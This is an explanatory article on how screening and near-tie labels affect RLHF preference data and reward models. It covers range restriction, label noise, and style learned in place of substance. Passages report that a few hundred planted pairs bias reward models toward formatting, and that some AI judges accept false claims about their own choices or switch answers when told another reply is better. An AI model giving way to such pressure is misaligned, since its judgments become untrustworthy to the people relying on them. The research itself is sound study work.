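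A filter can select on the preference label only if it is applied after labeling. The Llama 3 and HelpSteer2 teams removed pairs with weak preferences, which cuts out the middle of the outcome's distribution and widens its spread. *Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) calls an increase in spread "range enhancement" and warns that studies can overestimate correlations when they leave out the middle of a distribution. If a continuous preference score correlates at 0.60 with a predictor, discarding the middle 22% of scores would raise the correlation to about 0.65 and the slope from 0.60 to about 0.70. Dropping near-ties can therefore make judges' preferences look stronger than they were.

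When selection acts only on predictors in the model, it first reduces predictive accuracy and the precision of estimates. With u = 0.47, the standard error of the slope in a linear regression is 2.1 times as large as it would be without selection, for the same number of observations. A team would need about 4.6 times as many observations to estimate the slope as precisely. The loss of precision per label is different when the label only records which response won.

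Range restriction also lowers accuracy in logistic models, such as the Bradley-Terry model. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) simulated medical predictions with a single predictor and measured accuracy by the c-statistic, the chance that a patient who has the outcome receives a higher predicted risk than one who doesn't. Reducing the predictor's standard deviation from 1 to 0.75 lowered the c-statistic from 0.92 to 0.88, although the true coefficient was 3 in both cases.

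In another of their simulations, the spread rose to 1.5 and the true coefficient dropped to 2. The c-statistic stayed at 0.92 even though the model's coefficient was now wrong. With that much spread, a correct model would be expected to reach 0.96. By the same logic, a reward model that scores lower on screened pairs than on unscreened ones is not necessarily worse, and equal scores don't rule out a problem.

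Real medical data show the same pattern. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes an analysis of several heart disease studies in which the c-statistic was about 0.05 higher for each five-year increase in the standard deviation of age.

### The dispute over corrections

Psychologists agree on the correction formulas but not on which value of u to use in them. In 2022, Paul Sackett and three colleagues argued that reviews of hiring tests had overcorrected for years. The reviews had taken values of u from studies in which employers used the test to select applicants, then applied them to studies of existing employees, who had usually been hired by other means. These employees' test scores would have kept most of their spread, so a large correction would make the test seem more predictive than it was.

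The main example in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, by Sackett, Berry and colleagues, is John Hunter's influential 1983 analysis of a government aptitude test. Hunter didn't have the spread of scores among applicants, so he estimated it by pooling workers from many different jobs. This gave a u (the ratio of the selected workers' standard deviation to the applicants') of 0.67. Starting from a later reanalysis of the original reports, Sackett, Berry and colleagues calculate 0.86. With these values, Thorndike's formula would raise an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.36 and 0.29, respectively.

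When critics accused them of all-or-nothing thinking, Sackett and colleagues replied that researchers should correct a correlation when they have the information to do so and otherwise leave it alone. They accept that this will usually give a slight underestimate. *The need for considered estimation versus conservative estimation* (2025) argues that this approach biases comparisons between hiring methods. It recommends careful corrections for every method and tests of how much the results depend on the assumptions. The debate continued in September 2025, when several of the critics co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

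Corrections are also often too small. Le and Schmidt point out that using the formula for direct restriction when selection was indirect typically leaves the correlation too low. A 1981 review of more than 700 studies, which Carretta and Ree quote, recommended reporting both corrected and uncorrected correlations.

Correlations from published preference datasets usually can't be corrected reliably, because an outsider would have to guess u. A team that builds its own dataset can avoid this problem by recording the spread of quality before and after screening.

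### From single responses to pairs

Psychologists usually study one score per person, but a preference label depends on the difference between two responses to the same prompt. If both responses are drawn at random from the same pool, the difference in their substance has twice the variance of substance in that pool. This is true before and after screening, so u is the same for differences as for single responses, and the formula works for a continuous rating of how strongly the judge prefers one response. It doesn't apply directly when a team pairs the best response with a random lower-rated one, as in UltraFeedback, because the two responses then come from different distributions.

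For preference pairs, the relevant spread is within each prompt, and it can be very different from the spread across the dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores for responses to 5,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.47 overall but 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores. Much of the overall agreement therefore came from GPT-5 giving higher scores on prompts where responses were better on average, which doesn't help in choosing between two responses to the same prompt.

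A team can measure u correctly for the whole dataset and still get the wrong answer. Suppose 81% of the variance in quality lies between prompts and the team keeps the best 20% of responses to each prompt. The standard deviation of quality falls to 92% of its original value across the dataset, but to 47% within each prompt. A single cutoff for all prompts can have the opposite effect, because it may remove every response to the hard prompts and very few to the easy ones.

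Landesberg also had GPT-5 compare responses directly. Among pairs it had scored equally when rating each response separately, its choice matched the reference 66% of the time when the reference gap was small and 94% when the gap was large. The same judge can therefore look much more accurate when the responses are further apart.

Thorndike's correction does not apply to the labels themselves. It assumes constant scatter around the regression line, but the variance of a binary label is greatest when each response is equally likely to win and shrinks as one becomes more likely to win. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* notes that most research on corrections has dealt with continuous outcomes, while many fields use binary ones. The formula also does not apply to a reward model's accuracy or the rate of agreement between judges, because these are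 not correlations.

Correcting for range restriction changes the correlation a team reports, but it doesn't affect training because the reward model still learns from the same pairs. Admissions offices can't observe how rejected applicants would have done, but a preference team can ask judges to compare some of the responses it removed.

The reassuring result about slopes also holds only if some variation remains. In the invented model, substance is continuous, so the responses that pass the screen still differ in it. A fact check may instead record only whether a response contains a false statement. If the check is perfect and the team removes every response that fails, u is zero for this variable. Thorndike's formula then becomes 0/0, the slope is undefined, and collecting more pairs of the same kind would not help.

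## Why near-ties produce unreliable labels

Range restriction makes labels less reliable because a judge's chance of choosing the better response depends on how much better it is. In a near-tie, even a careful, competent judge will choose the worse response almost half the time. Asking more judges helps little, and if each pair has only one label, no algorithm can reliably identify the wrong labels afterwards.

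### How often a label is right

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better response has only a 55% chance of being preferred when the quality gap is 0.2. A team can have several people label each pair and use the majority label, which works well when the gap is wide.

| Quality gap | One judge is right | Majority of three is right | Judges needed for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
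| 2 | 88% | 96% | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 82% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% | about 43 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 57% | about 270 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 54% | about 1,080 |

When the gap is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of judges needed for the same accuracy. At a gap of 0.2, the majority of five judges, the most that Nvidia used per pair for HelpSteer2, would be right only 59% of the time. These figures assume that judges make mistakes independently. If they share a bias, adding more judges can make the majority wrong more often.

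The share of correct labels in a dataset depends on the spread of the quality gaps and on how sensitive the judges are to them. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, calculate this share for normally distributed quality. Judges label 67.5% of pairs correctly if the gap has a variance of 1, 72.5% if it is 2, and 84.3% if it is 10. The paper describes these as variances of a single response's quality, but the percentages match the variance of the gap. Doubling the judges' sensitivity has the same effect as doubling every gap, so a team can get better labels by finding more sensitive judges or by comparing more varied responses.

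In the invented model of substance and style, where judges are equally competent in every case, about 73% of labels are correct before screening. This falls to about 70% under the lenient screen, which keeps 85% of responses, and to about 64% under the strict screen, which keeps the top 20% by substance. Two independent judges would agree on 64% of pairs from the unscreened pool and 56% of pairs from the strictly screened one.

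### Why a team can't clean the labels afterwards

Many methods look for wrong labels by finding pairs where the label contradicts the trained model. This works when the gap in quality is wide, because if the model is confident that one response is much better, a label favoring the other is probably wrong. But in a near-tie, a label is almost as likely to favor the worse response as the better one, so a contradiction is only weak evidence of an error.

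Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, proved a limit on any such method. Suppose that someone has reversed half of all labels at random and we want to know whether a particular label is one of them. Even if we know the true quality gap d exactly, the best possible guess from one label is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|).

The chance that a label is reversed is 12% for a gap of 2 and 45% for a gap of 0.2. Identifying every reversed label in a dataset of n pairs requires gaps on the order of the natural logarithm of n, which is about 9.2 for 10,000 pairs. If a fixed share of the pairs have gaps below some limit, the chance of identifying every reversed label falls to zero as the dataset grows, whatever method the team uses.

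Luo and colleagues' method weights each pair and can reverse a label that strongly conflicts with the model's prediction. When they used it to fine-tune a language model on data with 10–30% of the labels flipped, the model's win rate did not fall as the share of flips rose, and it beat ordinary direct preference optimization on clean labels. But the method keeps the full weight on labels that conflict only mildly with the model's prediction, so most wrong labels in near-ties would remain in the data.

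### Are close pairs the most informative?

Judges often mislabel near-ties, but there is an argument for collecting more of them. If one response is certain to win, we learn nothing new from the label. The label's variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first response wins. This variance is largest in a tie, so by this measure a close pair seems to be the best use of a judge's time.

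The measure leaves out how much the two responses differ. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the standard result for logistic regression. If a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, then the information that one label gives about a feature's weight is

(difference in the feature)² × p(1 − p).

With a single feature of weight 1, the difference in the feature equals the quality gap. At a gap of 0.2, p(1 − p) is 0.2475, close to its maximum of 0.25, but the squared difference is only 0.04, so their product is 0.0099. At a gap of 2, p(1 − p) falls to 0.105, but the squared difference is 4, so the product is 0.42. One label on the wider pair therefore gives about as much information about the weight as 42 labels on the closer one.

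Information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, and falls to 0.28 at a gap of 4. Shen and colleagues compare pairs with very wide gaps to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. They tested eight ways of choosing pairs to label, and the two that took both factors into account performed best and most consistently.

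Two responses can also be tied in quality while differing a lot in their features. Suppose one response is ahead by 0.6 in substance but behind by 2 in style. With weights of 1 on substance and 0.3 on style, these differences cancel out. One label on this pair gives about nine times as much information about the substance weight as a label on a pair that differs only by 0.2 in substance. A near-tie can therefore be worth labeling when the responses are very different, though not when they are nearly identical.

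A strict screen on substance makes such differences rarer. In the invented model, if p(1 − p) stayed the same, a team would need 4.6 times as many labels to estimate the weight on substance as precisely, just as in linear regression. But p(1 − p) is higher for closely matched pairs, which offsets part of the loss. Its average, weighted by the squared difference in substance, rises from 0.10 to 0.18, so the team needs about 2.6 times as many labels.

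That factor depends on how sensitive the judges are. If they were much less sensitive, p(1 − p) would be near 0.25 for almost every pair and the factor would approach 4.6. If they were several times as sensitive, the factor could fall to 1 or below, because many unscreened pairs would be too easy to be informative.

Each label from the screened pool gives about a fifth more information about the weight on style, because the screen makes the comparisons closer without reducing differences in style. A team that screens on substance and collects the same number of labels will therefore learn less about how much judges value substance and slightly more about how much they value style.

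### What reward models learn from close pairs

The clearest early evidence from real data comes from Meta, which tested its two Llama 2 reward models on held-out comparisons and grouped the results by how strongly the annotator had preferred the chosen response. Each model's accuracy on its own kind of data was as follows.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
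|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

These figures measure agreement with the labels, so they reflect both the reward model's mistakes and the annotators'. A perfect reward model would agree with a label only as often as the label was right. At a gap of 0.2 it would score 55%, about what Meta's models scored on the closest pairs. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of pairs, which shifted toward close ones as Llama 2 improved.

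Meta also found that its annotators agreed with one another more often on pairs with clearer differences. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a similar pattern for people comparing arguments. Agreement was low overall, but people were more consistent when an AI judge had estimated a large gap in quality between the arguments. Those estimates may not match the true gaps.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the strength of preferences in Anthropic's 2022 dataset without relabeling it. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averaged the result over the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, which means that the models on average scored the rejected response higher, despite having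 been trained on the opposite label.

The team then had GPT-4 label a validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average difference, 54.4% of those with a difference near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. In one pair near zero, the user had asked for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the other asked what kind of program they were looking for.

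In the pairs with the lowest averages, the models gave a much higher score to the response that the label marks as worse, so these pairs are not near-ties. Some of the labels are probably plain mistakes, which also occur at wide gaps, though less often.

Wang and colleagues divided the training data into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and reversing the labels in those tenths improved the results. The next two tenths contained the near-ties, and models trained on them were right about half the time. Models trained on the other tenths did much better, though the highest tenth did not produce the best one. This fits the calculation that information declines once the gap becomes very wide, but the researchers attribute it to the model learning simple surface patterns.

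This experiment is somewhat circular because the reward models were used to judge the same labels they had learned from. Sun and colleagues avoided this by simulating the judges. A stronger reward model supplied the true quality of each response, and the simulated judges made more mistakes when two responses were close in quality. For each prompt, they scored ten responses and paired either the two in the middle of the ranking or the best with the worst. They then used reward models trained on these pairs to choose the best of 500 responses.

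Reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to improve the quality of the chosen responses, while those trained on pairs of the best and worst responses did much better. The middle responses were of average quality, so the problem was their closeness to each other rather than their quality. Sun and colleagues also found that random pairs were, on average, about as close as the middle pairs.

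The similarity of two texts is a poor measure of how close they are in quality. A single wrong digit can ruin an answer while barely changing the text, and two equally good answers can have no sentence in common. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) used a program that compares the meaning of texts to select pairs that differed substantially, and trained reward models only on those. This often helped a model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference for models with a billion or more.

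### How firmly people hold their choices

Labels may also be unreliable because people don't have firm preferences. In the original experiments on "choice blindness", researchers asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. Most people didn't notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with chatbot replies. Fifty people on the research platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. For half of the pairs, they had to explain their choice on a page that was supposed to show only the chosen reply. On four of these pages, Wu secretly showed the rejected reply instead.

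Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant correctly chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The next page instead showed the rejected reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

But participants who didn't object to a swap may still have had a preference. AI raters judged that 34.5% of the written explanations referred to the reply the participant had actually chosen, while only 21% clearly defended the swapped reply and 35.5% were too vague to tell. Wu also cites pupil measurements from another study that suggest some people notice a swap without reporting it.

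An ordinary labeling platform records the first choice without swapping it, so an undetected swap does not itself create a wrong label. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is a more direct sign that the labels are unreliable. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

Using AI judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Wu asked fifteen models to compare two replies, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always rejected the false claim, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When the models had given only their choice, without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. In a separate test, Wu correctly stated each model's choice but told it that the other reply was much better. Among the thirteen models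 with valid results, the median model switched its choice 91.4% of the time.

Wu concludes that judges are most easily misled about close pairs. That is plausible, but the experiment with people did not vary the quality gap. In the experiment with AI judges, a "weak" preference meant the model had chosen the reply the original human label rejected, which does not measure how close the two replies were.

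### Random flips and errors in near-ties

Reward models can still work when many labels are unreliable. Shen, Sharma and Qin flipped labels at random in four public datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. The researchers describe performance as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped. That is a fair summary for UltraFeedback, but it overstates the robustness of models trained on Anthropic's dataset, one of which kept only 79%.

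Random flips leave the better response ahead on average. If a fraction ε of all labels flip, the chance that a response receives the winning label changes from p to

1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2).

When 30% of labels are flipped, a response that would have won 88% of the time still wins 65% of the time, and one that would have won 55% of the time wins 52%. A reward model with enough data can therefore still learn the correct order, but it will underestimate the gap between the responses. Shen and colleagues also found that predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5 while accuracy held up. Each label also carries less information. For near-ties, a label keeps about (1 − 2ε)² of its original information, where ε is the flip rate. At 30% flips that is 16%, so the team needs about six times as many labels.

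Wu's reward models also show that accuracy can hide this damage. Wu randomly swapped up to half of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained two types of model on it, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped, and by 4.5 when 30% were. But its average difference between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. The larger model's halved at about 33%.

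These percentages are in addition to the mistakes already in the dataset. Wu estimates those at 10–15%, based on the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. But if both groups made mistakes independently and at the same rate, 63% agreement would mean each was wrong about 24% of the time.

Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses and scored the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The improvement shrank as the share of wrong labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. The damaged models still gave their chosen responses higher scores as the number of candidates grew, partly because the maximum of a larger set of scores tends to be higher even if the scores are meaningless.

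The model trained on pure noise, with half of the labels swapped at random, also tended to give longer responses higher scores. The paper describes the correlation between length and reward as rising from 0.16 to 0.39, but the first figure is a Pearson correlation for the original labels and the second is a rank correlation for the half-swapped labels. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped, then fell to 0.15 at 50%. When half of the labels are swapped at random, longer responses are no more likely to win than shorter ones, so the model's correlation with length must have come from something other than the labels, such as its starting parameters.

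Wu found that reversing labels did more damage in pairs with small margins, meaning small differences in reward score. Reversing all the labels in the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both types of model. The smaller model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs, close to the 44% for completely random labels. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the largest margins left the signal mostly intact and changed the smaller model's choice on 23% of test pairs.

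This result is the opposite of what the Bradley-Terry model would predict if margins measured true quality gaps. With normally distributed gaps, the closest 30% of pairs account for about 7% of the total difference in quality, while the widest 30% account for 58%, so reversing the labels of the widest pairs should do far more damage. The result also seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that a reward model learns almost nothing from near-ties. One possible explanation is that many pairs with small margins differ substantially in ways the reward model has only partly learned, so reversing their labels teaches it the wrong preferences. Until someone repeats the experiment with known quality gaps, the result is weak evidence that errors in near-ties are especially harmful.

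*Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (2026), a study of software that labels parts of images, finds that human errors are concentrated in near-ties. It models these errors either by replacing the choice with a coin flip or by always reversing it, and treats constant reversal as worse than any realistic annotator. Reversing every label in a group is much harsher than ordinary mistakes, which leave many labels correct.

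A small bias shared by judges can decide a near-tie. Suppose judges add 0.5 to the score of the response that sounds more confident, and that response is the worse one. At a quality gap of 2, the better response wins 82% of the time instead of 88%. At a gap of 0.2, it wins 43% of the time instead of 55%, so most judges choose the worse response. More labels cannot fix this, because the reward model will only learn the wrong order more precisely.

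Uniform random flips reverse the order of a pair on average only if more than half of the labels flip. A shared bias of 0.5 reverses every pair in which it favors the worse response and the gap is below 0.5, and screening makes such pairs more common. Tests with uniform flips are therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model will handle real mistakes in screened data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) accordingly proposes a training method in which the chance of a flip depends on the content and on how the two responses relate.

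### Error or taste

The account so far assumes that one response is truly better, but in many near-ties people may simply like different things, and then a label that goes against the majority is not a mistake. The Bradley-Terry formula does not distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. Sun and colleagues derive it from a model in which each person always makes the same choice, and labels vary only because people have different biases. A 55% win rate could mean that every judge is nearly indifferent, or that 55% firmly prefer one response and 45% firmly prefer the other.

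In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories by recent AI models and had to pick a winner each time. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement looks like a difference in taste rather than random choice. In each pair, one story came from a model trained to reason at length. One reader preferred that story in 80% of pairs, which would be extremely unlikely if they had chosen at random, while another preferred it in only 37%.

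The researchers checked how long readers took and whether any one reader caused the disagreement, and concluded that the readers probably valued different qualities in a story. Average ratings had been moderately reliable in an earlier study with larger differences between stories, so differences in taste may have mattered less when some stories were clearly worse.

Human readers were nearly evenly split, giving the reasoning model's story 55.2% of their votes, but an AI judge preferred it in 98.3% of pairs. The judge's preference was partly related to sentence length. A team that used this judge would get very consistent labels that did not represent what the readers thought.

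Other evidence suggests that people are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset by scoring each response separately and by comparing the two directly. Two annotators gave the same answer in 59% of direct comparisons, and a single annotator's scores matched their own direct comparison only 60% of the time. Weighted kappa, which here gives partial credit when one of the two answers is a tie, was 0.40 between annotators and 0.50 within the same annotator. People therefore seem to have some stable tastes of their own, but also to change their answers when the question is asked differently.

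Annotators also disagreed about different pairs in the two formats. The overlap between the sets of pairs with strong disagreement was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few pairs are ambiguous for everyone. Chance could explain some of this low overlap, because only two people judged each pair. If each has a 55% chance of choosing the better response, they will disagree about half the time, so the same near-tie could easily cause disagreement in one format and not the other.

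To distinguish labeling error from differences in taste, a team would need to ask the same people about the same pair more than once. If individuals keep changing their answers, the labels are noisy and averaging can help. If each person is consistent but people disagree with each other, averaging only shows which taste is more common. Screening responses for factual errors probably makes taste a larger share of the disagreement, since it removes errors that judges could have agreed on.

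## Whether the reward model learns style instead of substance

Screening candidates for factual accuracy can make a reward model give style too much weight relative to substance, but only if the model measures substance imperfectly. Other screens can have the opposite effect. Experiments show that reward models easily learn stylistic shortcuts, which are features that predict the label but aren't what the label was meant to reward. The claim that factual screening makes this worse is based on calculation, and no published experiment seems to have tested it directly.

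### Style's larger share of quality

In the invented model, the strict screen cuts the variance of substance from 1 to 0.22 but doesn't change the variance of style, so substance's share of the variance in quality falls from 92% to 71%.

Someone who saw only the style of two responses would pick the better one in 59% of pairs from the unscreened pool and 70% of pairs from the strictly screened one. For someone who saw only their substance, the figure would fall from 91% to 80%.

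A reward model that measured both attributes without error would still recover the true weights of 1 and 0.3 from either set of pairs, given enough labels.

### What happens if the model perceives substance poorly

A reward model can detect bullet points from the text alone, but it needs knowledge to judge whether a date is right. Suppose it measures style exactly but measures substance with a random error of variance 0.5.

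Random error in a predictor shrinks the weight that a regression gives it, an effect that statisticians call regression dilution. The true weight is multiplied by

variance of substance / (variance of substance + variance of the error).

In the unscreened pool this is 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, and in the strictly screened pool it is 0.22 / 0.72 = 0.30. The error is no larger in the screened pool, but substance itself varies much less. The weight on style stays at 0.3 in both pools because the model measures style exactly and style is independent of substance.

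Strict screening therefore raises the weight of style from just under half that of substance to equal weight, when the correct ratio is 0.3. Under the correct weights, a response that is one standard deviation behind in substance needs an advantage of 3.3 standard deviations in style to make up for it. For a reward model trained on unscreened pairs, an advantage of 2.2 is enough on average, and for one trained on strictly screened pairs, about 1 is enough.

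The model has become less sensitive to substance, but its learned weight on style has not increased. The ratio of the style weight to the substance weight still matters most when developers train a policy, because they can offset a change in the overall scale of the rewards by adjusting the penalty β.

These shrunken weights also best predict labels on new pairs from the same screened pool. If most of the difference in substance that the model measures is noise, the model should discount it. The weights become a problem when the model scores responses that vary more in substance than its training data did.

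The size of the effect depends on how accurately the reward model measures substance. With an error variance of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the strict screen would raise style's weight relative to substance only from 0.33 to 0.44. Reward models start out as language models that already encode a great deal of knowledge, so the error may be small for well-known facts but larger for the subtle differences that remain after a screen removes obvious mistakes.

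The calculation also treats labels as continuous ratings. With binary labels and the Bradley-Terry model, the part of substance that the reward model does not capture would shrink both weights by roughly another 5–10%, which hardly affects their ratio.

The result also holds when substance and style are correlated. Suppose their correlation in the pool is 0.3, perhaps because models that know more also write better. In the unscreened data, the reward model then puts extra weight on style, because style predicts the part of substance it can't measure. The strict screen reduces this extra weight, and the weight on style falls from 0.41 to 0.35. But the weight on substance falls much further, from 0.65 to 0.30, so the ratio of the style weight to the substance weight still rises from 0.63 to 1.17.

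### A different screen can reverse the effect

If a team keeps only the 20% of responses with the highest sum of substance and style, the two attributes become negatively correlated among those responses, at −0.64. A response one standard deviation better in style is then, on average, 0.64 standard deviations worse in substance.

A reward model that had no information about substance would learn a style weight of 0.3 − 0.64 = −0.34, so it would penalize good style. If it instead measured substance with the same error variance as before (0.5), it would learn weights of 0.42 on substance and −0.07 on style.

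Selecting on true quality shrinks both weights by the same factor, so their ratio is the same as it would be without a screen.

| Responses kept | Learned weight on substance | Learned weight on style | Style relative to substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Top 85% by substance | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Top 20% by substance | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Top 20% by true quality | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
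| Top 20% by the equal-weight sum | 0.42 | −0.07 | −0.18 |

The true weights are 1 and 0.3, so a perfect reward model would have 0.30 in the last column.

Whether screening teaches a reward model to favor style therefore depends on the screen. The argument applies to screens that act on substance and mostly ignore style, such as a strict fact-check. A lenient fact-check has little effect. If a team screens with a score that already overvalues style, the next reward model may even undervalue style.

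### What people's ratings reflect

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) shows how hard it is to learn the importance of errors that rarely occur. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 outputs for ten types of error, and another group rated the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5. Hosking et al. then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the rating.

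Refusing to answer had the largest effect. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's request had much smaller ones. The four rarest types of error, each occurring in less than 1% of outputs, got no weight. They included harmful content and bad grammar, which the researchers would normally expect to matter.

This result is partly due to the researchers' use of Lasso, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero. In Lasso's usual form, with the penalty they chose, an error present in 1% of outputs would need to lower the rating by more than about one point to get any weight. But any method would have difficulty here, because a dataset with almost no harmful outputs contains almost no evidence of how much people mind them.

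Factual errors were more common, so rarity doesn't explain the small weight on them. People seem to have missed many of them. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to answer either cautiously or assertively, and carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more of them when the response was assertive. Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of quality at 0.68, although the researchers note that better answers may sound more assertive.

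The dilution calculation leaves out this problem because it assumes that mistakes in judging substance are random, whereas here they depended on style. If confident wording makes a wrong answer look right, style gets credit for substance that isn't there, whether or not the candidates were screened. A reliable fact-check would help with this problem by removing many of those answers.

### Pairs that differ only in format

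An experiment on formatting comes closer to the situation after a perfect screen, where two responses have the same substance. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with UltraFeedback pairs whose quality scores differed by more than 1.0 and removed those containing bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the two responses were identical except that one had that formatting, and always labeled the formatted one as better.

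They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs per format, which also differed only in formatting. An unbiased model should score the formatted version higher about half the time. Without the added pairs, the model did so 57.5% of the time for bold text and 51% for lists. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the figures rose to 88% and 77.5%.

The dataset had about 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. The rest of the data had large differences in quality, but this did not protect the reward model. None of the remaining pairs contained the formatting, so they could not show that it was irrelevant, and in the added pairs only the formatting could explain the label.

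The bias also affected the policy. When Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to choose training pairs for a Llama 3 model, the trained versions used more bold text and lists than the original, even with the reward model trained without any added pairs.

Real judges wouldn't choose the formatted response every time, but AI judges can come close. On the same test pairs, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time, counting ties as half. A team that used GPT-4 Turbo to compare equally correct responses would get labels similar to the ones in this experiment.

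### When near-ties reduce the reliance on style

However, near-ties don't always teach style, and they can have the opposite effect if their labels are random. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyze two ways preference training comes to rely on irrelevant features. One is that the preferred responses have more of the feature on average, as in the formatting experiment. The other is that the feature correlates with real differences in quality, so training attributes part of those differences to the feature. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix either problem.

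Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in the irrelevant feature, and to choose each pair's winner at random. These labels push the two scores closer together if the model already scores one response higher, and change nothing if the scores are equal.

In a follow-up study, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) tested which ties work best. They trained a small language model to recommend one of two hotels. A hotel's quality depended on price, distance and star rating, plus a fixed random term. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, happened to correlate with quality in the training data but pointed to the worse hotel in the test data. The model chose the better hotel 74.6% of the time after training with 500 randomly picked ties, and 92.1% of the time after training with 500 ties on which the original model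 had shown the strongest preferences.

The effect of a factual screen therefore depends on how judges break near-ties. If they choose at random, the extra near-ties should make the reward model rely less on style. If they share a taste for lists or confident wording, the reward model will learn that taste from the same pairs. Human judges probably fall somewhere in between. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that the responses people preferred on the website Chatbot Arena averaged 192 words, versus 160 for those they rejected, though the longer answers may also have been better.

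Random labels also help only if the pairs are ties. In the discussion of *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a post about the method, the researchers accept that the method can't correct for anything a careful judge would miss. If two answers look equally good even on close inspection but one is wrong, labeling them as a tie teaches the model that the mistake doesn't matter.

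### How reward models trade style against correctness

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) measure this trade-off directly with *RM-Bench*, a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect responses in chat, mathematics, code and safety. For chat, they had GPT-4o write a correct answer, used a special prompt to plant factual errors in it, and had people check both. GPT-4o then produced three versions of every response: a short one, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one with Markdown formatting.

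Comparing every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one gives three levels of difficulty. The correct response has a more elaborate style than the incorrect one in easy comparisons, the same style in normal ones, and a less elaborate style in hard ones.

The best reward model overall, from the Skywork project, was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. A hard accuracy near 50% means that the wrong answer's more elaborate style roughly canceled out the right answer's advantage of being correct. Hard accuracy varied widely by subject and was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, where the model usually preferred the more elaborate wrong answer.

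*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a reward model trained on about 74,500 Skywork pairs. The model's accuracy fell from 87.6% on easy comparisons to 70.0% on the middle level and 42.0% on hard ones. A debiasing method raised hard accuracy to 54.3% but lowered easy accuracy to 74.0%. This model served as a comparison in an experiment, so its scores aren't evidence of how well the strongest reward models of 2026 perform.

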